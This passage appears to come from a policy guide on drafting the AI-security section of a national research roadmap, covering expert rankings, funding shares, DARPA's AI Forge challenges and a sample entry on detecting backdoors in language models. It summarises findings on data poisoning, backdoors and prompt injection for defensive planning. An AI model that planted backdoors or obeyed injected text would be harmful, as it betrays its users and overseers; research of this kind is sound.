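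When nobody knows enough to choose a limit, the first milestone can be the test itself, including the scenarios, a trained red team and a measured rate for current systems. Judging by GARD's shared tools, a programme can achieve this even if its defences disappoint. In a roadmap with milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years, like the community roadmap of 2019, the later milestones cannot list attacks that nobody has invented, but they can set the attackers' budget and access and require attackers to use the best methods available on the day of the test.

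## Ranking priorities and dividing the money

A testable milestone helps a funder judge a project already under way, but not choose between projects. There are sixteen questions on adversarial examples, prompt injection, poisoning and model theft, probably too many for one national programme to fund at once. Two groups of researchers have asked experts to rank work of this kind. Their results are a useful starting point, although one or two votes could have moved some entries far up or down the rankings.

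### The July 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 senior specialists to interviews, and five took part. The researchers drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts on each one. The final list had 68 projects.

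Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort includes money, technical difficulty and the need for coordination. The last term assumes that a new project and the existing ones each contribute an equal share of the benefit.

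| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Shared hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking the computers it runs on |
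| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof weight module | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard taxonomy |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Government background checks for company staff |

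Only information sharing and the risk management framework are on both lists. Most of the first list needs government action or years of engineering, while much of the second consists of documents and shared resources. Confidential computing scored nearly five times as high as the resource hub for importance, but the hub scored about 100 times as high for cost-effectiveness. Irregular acknowledges in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. A funder who used only the second list would pay for a lot of guidance and very little research.

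The formula also treats all crowded subjects alike. A tenth taxonomy probably adds little, but ten teams trying different ways to find a backdoor may be more likely to succeed than one.

The order within each list is fragile. If one of 14 raters changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average importance would rise by 90 ÷ 14, or about 6.4 points. The top five projects were less than 6 points apart, so one vote could have put any of them first. Raters could also skip projects, which gave the remaining votes more weight.

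Neither list has an entry specifically on adversarial examples or data poisoning; the nearest entries are formal verification, red teaming and standards. Gekker and colleagues say the field focused on adversarial machine learning early on, when models were narrow components of larger systems. They concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models, and they define AI security to include using AI for defence, which is why their list includes secure code, in fifth place. They published scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts rated projects on poisoning poorly or had none to rate.

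Some of the authors have commercial interests related to particular entries. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company sells red teaming and audits. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, although the published list omits them because they already appear in the other one. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. He disclosed that the company could benefit from the recommendations on permission frameworks, formal verification and risk management, which are three of the ten entries ranked most important. The scores came from outside experts, so these interests are not evidence of bias, but a government should still have a separate group rescore these entries before it commits money to them.

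### An earlier survey with a similar result

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. Participants rated only the areas they knew. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. It was tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating and used the result to rank the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

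| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Defences against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Robustness to adversarial changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |

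Only four people rated each of the last four areas. If one rater had scored poisoning a point higher on both questions, it would have tied for 19th place, and a point lower on both would have put it 50th. The threshold for harm also disadvantages attacks that do limited damage each time but happen often, such as tricking a benefits chatbot into revealing claimants' details.

Both studies favour work on agents and the protection of weights over work on adversarial examples. That may be right for developers of large language models, but a government also uses image classifiers and fraud detectors, and either study would be little help to an army choosing a classifier for its drones. O'Brien and colleagues had a separate area for the robustness of vision systems, but too few people rated it for it to be ranked.

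### Attack papers and defence papers

Publication counts are another guide to what researchers neglect. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) in security journals and conferences and 1.12 to 1 (332 to 297) in AI ones. Computer vision was an exception among the AI venues, with attack papers outnumbering defence papers by more than four to one at CVPR, one of its main conferences.

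Zhang thinks reviewers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt, without making the models much less useful. Every new chatbot also gives attackers something new to break. Defence can also cost more than attack. Researchers have extracted neural networks by taking physical measurements of a chip with ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require a new chip design. The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, because companies rarely publish the defences they use.

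The totals depend heavily on which reviews are counted. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. That ratio falls to 1.10 without the black-box review and rises to 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. Citations also lag behind new research and reflect what reviewers chose to discuss. Zhang left out papers that mainly present benchmarks or datasets, which are among the things public money is best suited to provide.

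One objection is that research on attacks has to come first, because nobody can design a good defence against a threat they don't understand. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for adversarial examples or model extraction, which researchers have studied for years. The gap between attack and defence papers also widened from 2017 to 2022, when one might have expected it to narrow as the field grew.

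Published defences have repeatedly failed, which suggests another reason to keep funding attack research. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested. Their work would presumably count as attack research, yet buyers could learn from it which products not to rely on. A funder who moved money from attacks to defences might get more defences that nobody had tested properly. A better rule would be to reserve part of every defence grant for an independent team to attack the result.

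Zhang also considers whether the field lacks usable defences rather than papers about them. If so, some of the money could go to engineers who make promising defences fast enough for everyday use and maintain them, which is work that few academic journals would publish.

### What share of the money goes to security

In September 2019, Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, told a conference that less than 1 per cent of AI research and development funding went to security. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reported the remark without a source for the figure, and it is unclear whether he meant American federal funding or all funding. IARPA funded such research, so Matheny was well placed to make an estimate, but nobody can check it and it is now seven years old.

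Federal budget data are more recent, but NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has no separate line for protecting AI systems. The closest is the AI-related part of research on cybersecurity and privacy.

| | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research reported by agencies | $3,911 million | $4,191 million | $2,823 million |
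| AI-related research on cybersecurity and privacy | $151 million | $200 million | $66 million |
| Share | 3.9% | 4.8% | 2.3% |

These shares are not estimates of spending on AI security. The second row probably includes a lot of work that uses AI to defend other computers. A third of its 2025 figure came from ARPA-H, a health research agency, which requested nothing under this heading for 2026. The row leaves out security research that agencies count under AI, where it is one of six areas of focus and has no separate amount. DARPA has no entry in the row, although it ran GARD, and IARPA does not appear in the budget tables.

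Matheny's claim held in 2025 only if all federal research on protecting AI cost less than about $42 million. The National Science Foundation alone put $44 million into the cybersecurity row that year, but how much of that went to protecting AI systems is unknown. The claim could be true, or it could be wrong by a factor of several.

A roadmap could fix this at little cost by asking agencies to report spending on securing AI systems separately from spending on using AI for security. Without that baseline, a government cannot show that it has kept a promise to double its spending on AI security. In an earlier consultation on the strategic plan, CSET recommended making transparency about federal AI research a separate priority.

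### What industry will not pay for

When American officials began work on a new strategic plan in April 2025, they wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it would pay particular attention to "areas that industry is unlikely to address", because some research serves the country without bringing immediate commercial returns.

The test works better on parts of a subject than on the whole. For example, a developer has good reason to keep poisoned text out of its own training data, but little reason to tell others how much gets through. For each question, an author can ask who would suffer if an attack succeeded, and whether a company that prevented it could keep the benefit.

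A lack of private funding does not by itself justify public funding. Companies are unlikely to pay for another half-point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the public would gain little from it either. Funders should therefore judge whether a project is important before asking whether companies would fund it. Partnerships need particular care, because companies may be keenest to join projects they would have funded anyway.

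The consultation drew 332 relevant responses, according to NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), and many organisations wanted the money spent on something other than AI security. *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends making "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research and prioritising work that connects a system's technical design to its performance. *BRT Response to NITRD ROI*, from Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, lists partnerships with industry and better infrastructure for innovation among its priorities.

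Security is much more prominent in *Response to OSTP RFI* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that led the 2025 expert survey. The response proposes four goals: better security and testing of models, secure supply chains and infrastructure, ways to monitor adversaries' AI, and secure multi-agent systems. Its summary does not mention poisoning or adversarial examples by name.

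These submissions are only a small sample, but they show what a section on AI security competes with. Its author could argue that security research also serves the other goals. For example, a hospital that wants an agent to answer its e-mail needs to know that a stranger's message cannot take control of the agent. This argument is strongest for prompt injection and weakest for attacks so far seen only in laboratories.

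### Matching the instrument to the problem

A low tractability score may mean that the proposed grant is too small. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study rated supply-chain security 4.57 for importance but only 3.00 for tractability at $10 million over two years. The researchers recommended spending less than $10 million on projects that could produce results within two years, such as independent evaluations and test environments for groups of agents. They recommended coordinated programmes lasting two to five years, with more than $10 million in funding, for supply chains and confidential computing.

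The kind of funding matters as well as the amount.

| Instrument | Works best when | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Nobody knows which approach will work | Proving a guarantee against stickers on road signs | Each team measures success in its own way |
| Directed programme | Several teams' work has to fit together | Building a sealed device and trying to break it | The plan becomes outdated before the programme ends |
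| Challenge | A result is easy to score but hard to achieve | Finding backdoors in large language models | Teams tune their methods to the test |
| Shared computing | Researchers have the idea but not the machines | Training matched pairs of robust and ordinary models | Users with no security question take up the time |
| Permanent laboratory | The work needs secrecy or repeated measurement | Tracking how much effort it takes to jailbreak public services | The cost continues after the need has passed |

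A prize challenge suits a problem that many teams can afford to attempt. It would work badly for the experiments on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, because few universities would train dozens of language models for the chance of a prize. Those experiments belong in a government laboratory, although a laboratory is a long commitment, and Britain has budgeted £60 million a year for one.

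Some problems need more than one form of support. In TrojAI, IARPA paid selected teams through a directed programme and also let outsiders enter the challenge. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining project funding with training for new researchers and subsidised access to the most capable models. A grant for testing agents is worth less if the team cannot afford the models that people use.

### An allocation with invented numbers

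Suppose a government has $25 million and five candidate projects. The scores and costs below are invented. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a high "industry gap" score means that companies would do little of the work themselves.

| Project | Harm prevented | Chance of progress | Industry gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that untrusted text cannot control | 5 | 4 | 3 | $9 million |
| Sealed device for a drone's model weights | 5 | 2 | 3 | $15 million |
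| Challenge on detecting backdoors | 4 | 2 | 5 | $12 million |
| Physical trials of attacks designed on substitute models | 3 | 4 | 4 | $7 million |
| Blind test for identifying distilled models | 2 | 3 | 5 | $5 million |

One official gives harm 60 per cent of the weight and the other two scores 20 per cent each. The agent project then gets:

0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.4

A second official gives the 60 per cent to the industry gap instead. Each official funds projects in order of score until the money runs out.

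| Project | Harm weighted most | Industry gap weighted most |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.4 (funded) | 3.6 |
| Sealed device | 4.0 (funded) | 3.2 |
| Backdoor challenge | 3.8 | 4.2 (funded) |
| Physical trials | 3.4 | 3.8 (funded) |
| Blind test | 2.8 | 4.0 (funded) |

Both officials spend $24 million and agree on every score and cost, but they fund none of the same projects. They disagree about what public money is for, so more ratings from experts would not settle the matter.

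Dividing the first official's scores by cost gives a third ranking. The blind test moves from last place to first because it is cheap, followed by the agents and the physical trials. Those three cost $21 million, and the remaining $4 million is too little for either of the other projects. Gekker and colleagues' cost-effectiveness scores also favour easy projects. An equal split would be even worse, because $5 million would fully fund only the blind test. It would cover only a third of the sealed device, which gives no protection unless it is finished.

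With $36 million, both officials would fund the agents and the backdoor challenge. A government could start with those two while it debates the rest. It should set the weights before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can adjust them to make a favourite project win. It should also hold some money in reserve, since the attack that matters most in three years may be one that nobody has listed yet.

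## Structuring and drafting the section

After a government has chosen its projects, the roadmap's author first has to decide where to put them. The author can give attacks on AI their own section or spread them across sections such as health, defence and transport. The choice affects who is accountable for the work and whether anyone can later find out what it cost.

### A separate section or security throughout

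A separate section lets the author name one responsible official and one budget, and it makes changes easier for readers to see. Anyone who compared the budget memos for fiscal 2027 and 2028 could tell that the line on adversarial robustness was missing from the later one. But a single line is easy to cut, and people who build hospital software may never read a section written for security specialists.

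Distributing the questions across sections lets those people consider them while they can still act on them. The designers of a benefits chatbot, for example, decide early which tools it may use, and that decision is hard to reverse. However, each section may leave security to the others.

Distributed spending is also hard to count. The European Union committed at least 20 per cent of its 2014–2020 budget to climate action, and the European Commission reported spending €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this figure was at least €72 billion too high, and found that some of the spending was not relevant to the climate. Without the €72 billion, the share falls from about 20 per cent to about 13. A roadmap would have the same problem if it counted the whole budget of a transport project with one security test as AI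 security spending.

A single budget line can miss AI spending. Federal Budget IQ, which analyses American research budgets, put the National Institutes of Health's planned AI spending for fiscal 2025 at $1.12 billion, of which only $309 million was core AI research. NITRD deals with this by reporting both the spending in its AI research category and the AI work that agencies report under other categories.

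It is usually best to combine a separate security section with a few security requirements for the other sections. The separate section covers questions that several departments share, such as how to find a backdoor in a downloaded model. It also sets the requirements for the other sections. For example, any project that will deploy a model could be required to submit a threat model with its proposal, let outsiders attack the system before launch, and report its security spending separately. The security section's budget should cover the outside testers, because otherwise most projects will probably just add a paragraph about security to their proposals.

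Someone also needs the authority to delay a launch after a bad test, because coordination alone may achieve little. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the Commission's coordination of AI plans with member states had limited effects. American drafters may be able to use a 2024 law that requires the White House budget office to achieve cross-agency goals within a presidential term. GAO's *OMB and Selected Agencies Need to Fully Address New Requirements* (2026) gives cybersecurity as an example of a cross-agency issue. A four-year term is long enough to start testing government AI systems, but probably too short for a breakthrough in provable robustness.

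### Four ways to arrange the questions

Suppose the section covers how an army can find a backdoor in the pre-trained model behind a drone's classifier. The author could put this question under any of four headings, depending on how they organise the section.

| Organised by | Heading | Works well for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Data poisoning and backdoors | Matching questions to specialists | Attacks that combine several methods |
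| Life-cycle stage | Training | Giving each development team its own duties | Attacks that need access at two stages |
| Application | Military drones | Realistic threat models | Problems that many applications share |
| Mission | Finding enemy vehicles from the air | Testing complete systems | Basic research without an immediate user |

The European Commission organised its SecureAI topic mostly by type of attack. A section organised by life-cycle stage could take its headings from the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), but a backdoor does not fit neatly under one stage because it involves both training and deployment.

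DARPA's SABER programme is organised by mission, and Bastian (2025) gave it a testable hypothesis, that a red team with SABER's mix of methods can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without it. If two such teams tested the same vehicle and the team without the mix found as many weaknesses, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Roadmap authors could usefully write a testable hypothesis for each of their entries.

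A national roadmap that serves many departments should probably sort its entries by type of attack, because researchers and reviewers tend to specialise that way. Each entry should name a real system and the people who will use the result. A defence ministry could reasonably sort by mission instead. Whatever the arrangement, the author should reserve an entry for combined attacks.

### AI Forge's challenges in June and November

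DARPA set up the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI to carry out DARPA's assignment in the AI Action Plan. In June 2026, DARPA published a guide for university teams, also called *AI Forge*, which NSF describes as the programme's roadmap. The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

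The guide has three themes, which it calls "thrusts": interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Each thrust has five challenges, and each challenge has a title, a one-sentence "driving question" and a long paragraph of background. DARPA plans to update the guide every six months. The table lists the five robustness challenges and what a funder would have to add to make each testable.

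| Challenge | What DARPA wanted | What a test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Models that stay reliable even if some of their training data is poisoned | The amount and type of poison, and the harm allowed |
| Adaptive adversaries | Defences that adjust while an AI attacker probes a system | The attacker's budget, and how much the defence must raise the cost of an attack |
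| Multi-agent systems | Groups of agents that keep working after an attacker takes over some of them | The share of agents taken over |
| Continual learning | Systems that learn from new data without absorbing an attacker's changes | The length of the attack and the accuracy to preserve |
| Benchmarking | Common tests that officials can rely on when they approve a system | A measure of how well the results predict performance in service |

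The background on poisoned data is a good model for other authors. In it, DARPA ruled out trying to guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, which it considered "likely intractable", and asked for ways to limit the damage instead. It told teams to state their threat models, including the stage of training at which the poison enters. It also suggested methods, such as bounding the influence of suspect data, without requiring any of them. In the challenge on continual learning, DARPA also stated its debatable assumption that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks.

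The June guide sets no numerical targets or deadlines for results. Its goal is for multi-agent systems to be "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failures, which no test could confirm. Benchmarking is the last of the five challenges, although teams working on the other four need a common way to measure progress. None of the five covers model theft or specifically addresses altered physical objects.

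By November the list had changed to four thrusts and nine challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the programme's website, lists two challenges for robustness. The first, preserving a mission's integrity against adaptive adversaries, continues a June challenge that had a similar name. The second is keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption.

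The main addition is recovery, which had no challenge of its own in June. The robustness thrust's new question includes whether operators can restore secure operations after an attack. Adding it makes sense for systems whose flaws developers often cannot patch. Poisoning, multi-agent systems and continual learning no longer have their own titles. Measurement seems to have moved to the new fourth thrust, AI assurance, which includes when officials can justify continued trust in a system.

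Broader titles leave room for attacks nobody has thought of yet, but they give applicants less guidance. A team with a new method for detecting backdoors would have to work out whether the method belonged under "compromise". The revision shortened the list but did not make success easier to judge, because the November titles and thrust questions contain no measurable targets.

Frequent revision can also cause problems for researchers. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each project lasts 12 months, so DARPA could revise the challenges twice before a project ends. A university can submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, and can resubmit a rejected idea only if it fits the new list. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information from universities, so these limits could affect many teams. A roadmap with a similar schedule should give each question a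 permanent number and record whether researchers have answered it or officials have merged or dropped it.

### A model outline

A framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can help with the rest of the section. *Combating Terrorism* (2004) compared seven national strategies with six desirable characteristics, and *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) used the same six. The outline below applies them to a 12-page section on AI security.

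| Part | Contents | Pages | GAO characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | What the section covers, how the author chose it, and who covers the borderline subjects left out | 1 | Purpose, scope and methodology |
| Systems and attackers | Three government systems with threat models, and the quality of the evidence on real attacks | 1 | Problem definition and risk assessment |
| Results so far | What earlier programmes achieved and which defences failed | 1 | Problem definition and risk assessment |
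| Research entries | Six questions with milestones, in order of priority | 6 | Goals, activities and performance measures |
| Money and responsibilities | A lead body and cost range for each entry, and a reserve for new attacks | 1 | Resources; organisational roles |
| Requirements for other sections | Threat models, outside tests and separate reports of spending | ½ | Integration and implementation |
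| Rules for all projects | Publication, access, legal protection and standards | 1 | Integration and implementation |
| Review | Dates, events that trigger an early review, and a record of changes | ½ | Goals, activities and performance measures |

The entries take up half the section because officials will turn them into calls for proposals. Many authors will have much less space. An author with a single page should keep one or two entries with their milestones and cut the general description of attacks, which readers can find elsewhere.

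### A complete entry on poisoning

This sample entry is for an American plan. The dates, costs and pass marks are illustrative.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem | Departments use language models that other organisations have trained. Someone who poisoned the training data, or altered the model before publishing it, may have left a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants the model to leak data or write insecure code when a trigger appears. The attacker can poison the training data or fine-tune the model, knows how the buyer's detector works, and can spend $100,000 on computing. The buyer has the weights but not the training data, and does not know the trigger. |
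| What is known | In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor at every model size tested. TrojAI's detectors transferred poorly to new kinds of model, and only about 1 per cent of the programme's models were large language models. |
| Question | Can a buyer find a backdoor in a large language model without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data? |
| First milestone | By 31 December 2028, NIST publishes the scores of existing detectors on 100 secret models, even if every detector fails. |
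| Final milestone | By 30 June 2030, a detector examines 500 clean and 100 backdoored models. It flags at least 60 of the backdoored ones and no more than one clean one, using no more than $500 of computing per model. |
| Conditions | An independent team first has three months with the finished detector to build backdoors that evade it. A backdoored model counts only if its trigger works at least 90 per cent of the time. |
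| Responsible body | NIST answers for both milestones, builds the clean models and runs the tests. IARPA pays the detector teams. A contractor builds the backdoors. |
| Resources | $12 million over three years: $5 million for models and testing, $5 million for four detector teams and $2 million for the attackers. |
| Review date | 31 January 2029, or within 60 days of a published attack that defeats all the leading detectors. |

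The pass marks are strict enough that a weak detector is unlikely to pass by luck. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models would have about a 4 per cent chance of flagging at most one of 500. Real backdoors are probably rare, so a department should still treat an alarm only as a reason to examine a model more closely, and the entry's author should tell buyers so.

NIST is a natural choice to run the test because it helped with TrojAI. One body is responsible for the milestones, so neither agency can wait for the other to act. The entry also describes what each body does, which helps if an agency changes its name. GovSignals already lists CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

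Authors often leave the resources line blank, sometimes for a legal or administrative reason. GAO found that the implementation plan for the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy listed 69 initiatives without giving a cost for any of them. The office responsible replied that White House budget guidance restricted the disclosure of plans for future years.

An author in that position can still publish the typical funding for a project. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle. A team could develop a detector for that amount but could not build and run the 600-model test.

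### Rules for publication, access and standards

Authors tend to concentrate on the research questions and forget the conditions under which people will work on them. Leaving these conditions to each grant agreement can delay projects, and a dispute may begin after a team has broken something.

Publication rules have to cover attacks as well as defences. GovSignals tells AI Forge applicants to use a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the results. That rule is good for a backdoor detector but risky for a working attack on a service people rely on. The published answers to applicants include no exception for such attacks.

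A roadmap could require teams to tell the affected developer first, then publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days. It should also cover attacks that still work when the period ends, since some flaws have no fix. The team could publish the success rate and a general description of the method, but give the working prompts or poisoned files only to vetted researchers. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar after their competition. A named panel should decide disputed cases by a deadline, with publication as the default if it misses the deadline, so that a company cannot suppress an embarrassing result by delaying.

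"Access to frontier models" is too vague to put in a call, because different questions require different kinds of access. Queries are enough to study jailbreaks of a public service, but a team that wants to measure one safeguard must be able to switch off the others. Looking for backdoors usually requires the weights, and an experiment on poisoning requires permission and computing power to train a model. The access clause should also guarantee that the developer will keep the same version available until the study ends, because otherwise the team may be unable to repeat its results.

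In AI Forge, members of the forum supply model credits, computing power and operational data, according to *Frontier AI for National Security* by Marge (2026), who manages the programme for DARPA. The first cycle offers cloud access rather than models that universities run themselves, which probably rules out white-box research on closed models. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, other foreign researchers need approval, and national laboratories cannot take part. Such limits may protect sensitive work, but they exclude some of the people best able to do it, so an author should explain which risk each limit addresses.

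Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a commercial service can break its terms of use and sometimes computer crime law. A government grant does not give them the owner's permission. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral over whether the researchers had followed the rules shows why the terms should be in writing. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, had OpenAI's permission for their extraction work.

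The funder can require companies that join a programme to give researchers written permission. The permission should list the systems and methods in scope, require researchers to stop if they reach personal data, and commit the company not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they keep to the terms. Research on companies that have not joined may need a change in the law or published guidance from prosecutors. A roadmap cannot provide either, but its author can name the department that should.

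Security sections also often omit links to standards bodies. A good test has little effect on what departments buy until it appears in a standard or a contract. DARPA wanted its benchmarking challenge to support certification decisions, but did not name a committee that would adopt the results. An entry should name the committee and its next deadline, and include funding for researchers' time at meetings, since universities rarely reward that work. For research on agents, the nearest deadline is 18 December 2026, when NIST stops taking comments on its draft taxonomy.

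Finally, each entry needs a review date and a consequence for missing it. A legal deadline alone did not keep the American AI research plan up to date. A stronger rule would stop an agency from issuing new calls under an entry whose review is overdue. Projects already under way should keep their funding so that researchers don't suffer for the officials' delay.

### A reviewer's checklist

Reviewers should check measures and costs first, because auditors have found problems with them for more than twenty years. In 2004 GAO found that strategies on terrorism and homeland security generally lacked priorities, milestones or performance measures. In 2024 it found that the National Cybersecurity Strategy and its implementation plan fully met four of the six characteristics it looks for, but lacked cost estimates and adequate measures of results. Its two recommendations were still open in August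 2025. The European Court of Auditors found the investment targets in EU plans for AI too vague and out of date.

The cyber director's office left out measures of results. GAO had suggested counting ransomware incidents and the money involved, about $886 million in 2021, but the office replied that these figures measured outputs and that measuring outcomes in cybersecurity was still an open research problem. Incident counts would be even harder to interpret for AI security, because victims may not notice an attack. A roadmap could instead call for yearly attacks on the same government systems, using the best methods available at the time, and for publishing how much time and money each successful attack took.

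Another warning sign is a promise to supply the details later. A reviewer should judge a draft by what is already in it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* reports that the action plan meant to accompany that strategy does not appear to have been released with it.

| Fault | How it shows in the text |
|---|---|
| Mixes security of AI with AI for security | One budget covers "AI and cybersecurity", or the main example is a tool that defends networks |
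| No threat model | "Malicious actors" appear without any access, budget or goal |
| Old list of attacks | Poisoning and altered images are there, but prompt injection and model theft are missing |
| Ignores earlier results | "More research is needed" follows a description of the threat, with no account of which defences failed |
| A goal that no project could miss | The main verbs are "advance", "explore" and "strengthen" |
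| A promise that no test could confirm | A system will "prevent all attacks" or be "impossible to manipulate" |
| Counts activity as success | Targets are for papers, workshops or grants |
| Easy test | The milestone names a fixed benchmark, or lets the developers choose the attacks |
| No owner | "Agencies should" do the work, or several agencies lead it jointly |
| No resources | The author mentions neither money nor computing power, or leaves both to a later plan |
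| Inflated spending | A project counts in full because one part of it concerns security |
| Missing rules | All results will be "open", with nothing on working attacks, model access or legal permission |
| No end date | Officials will review the section "regularly" or "as needed" |
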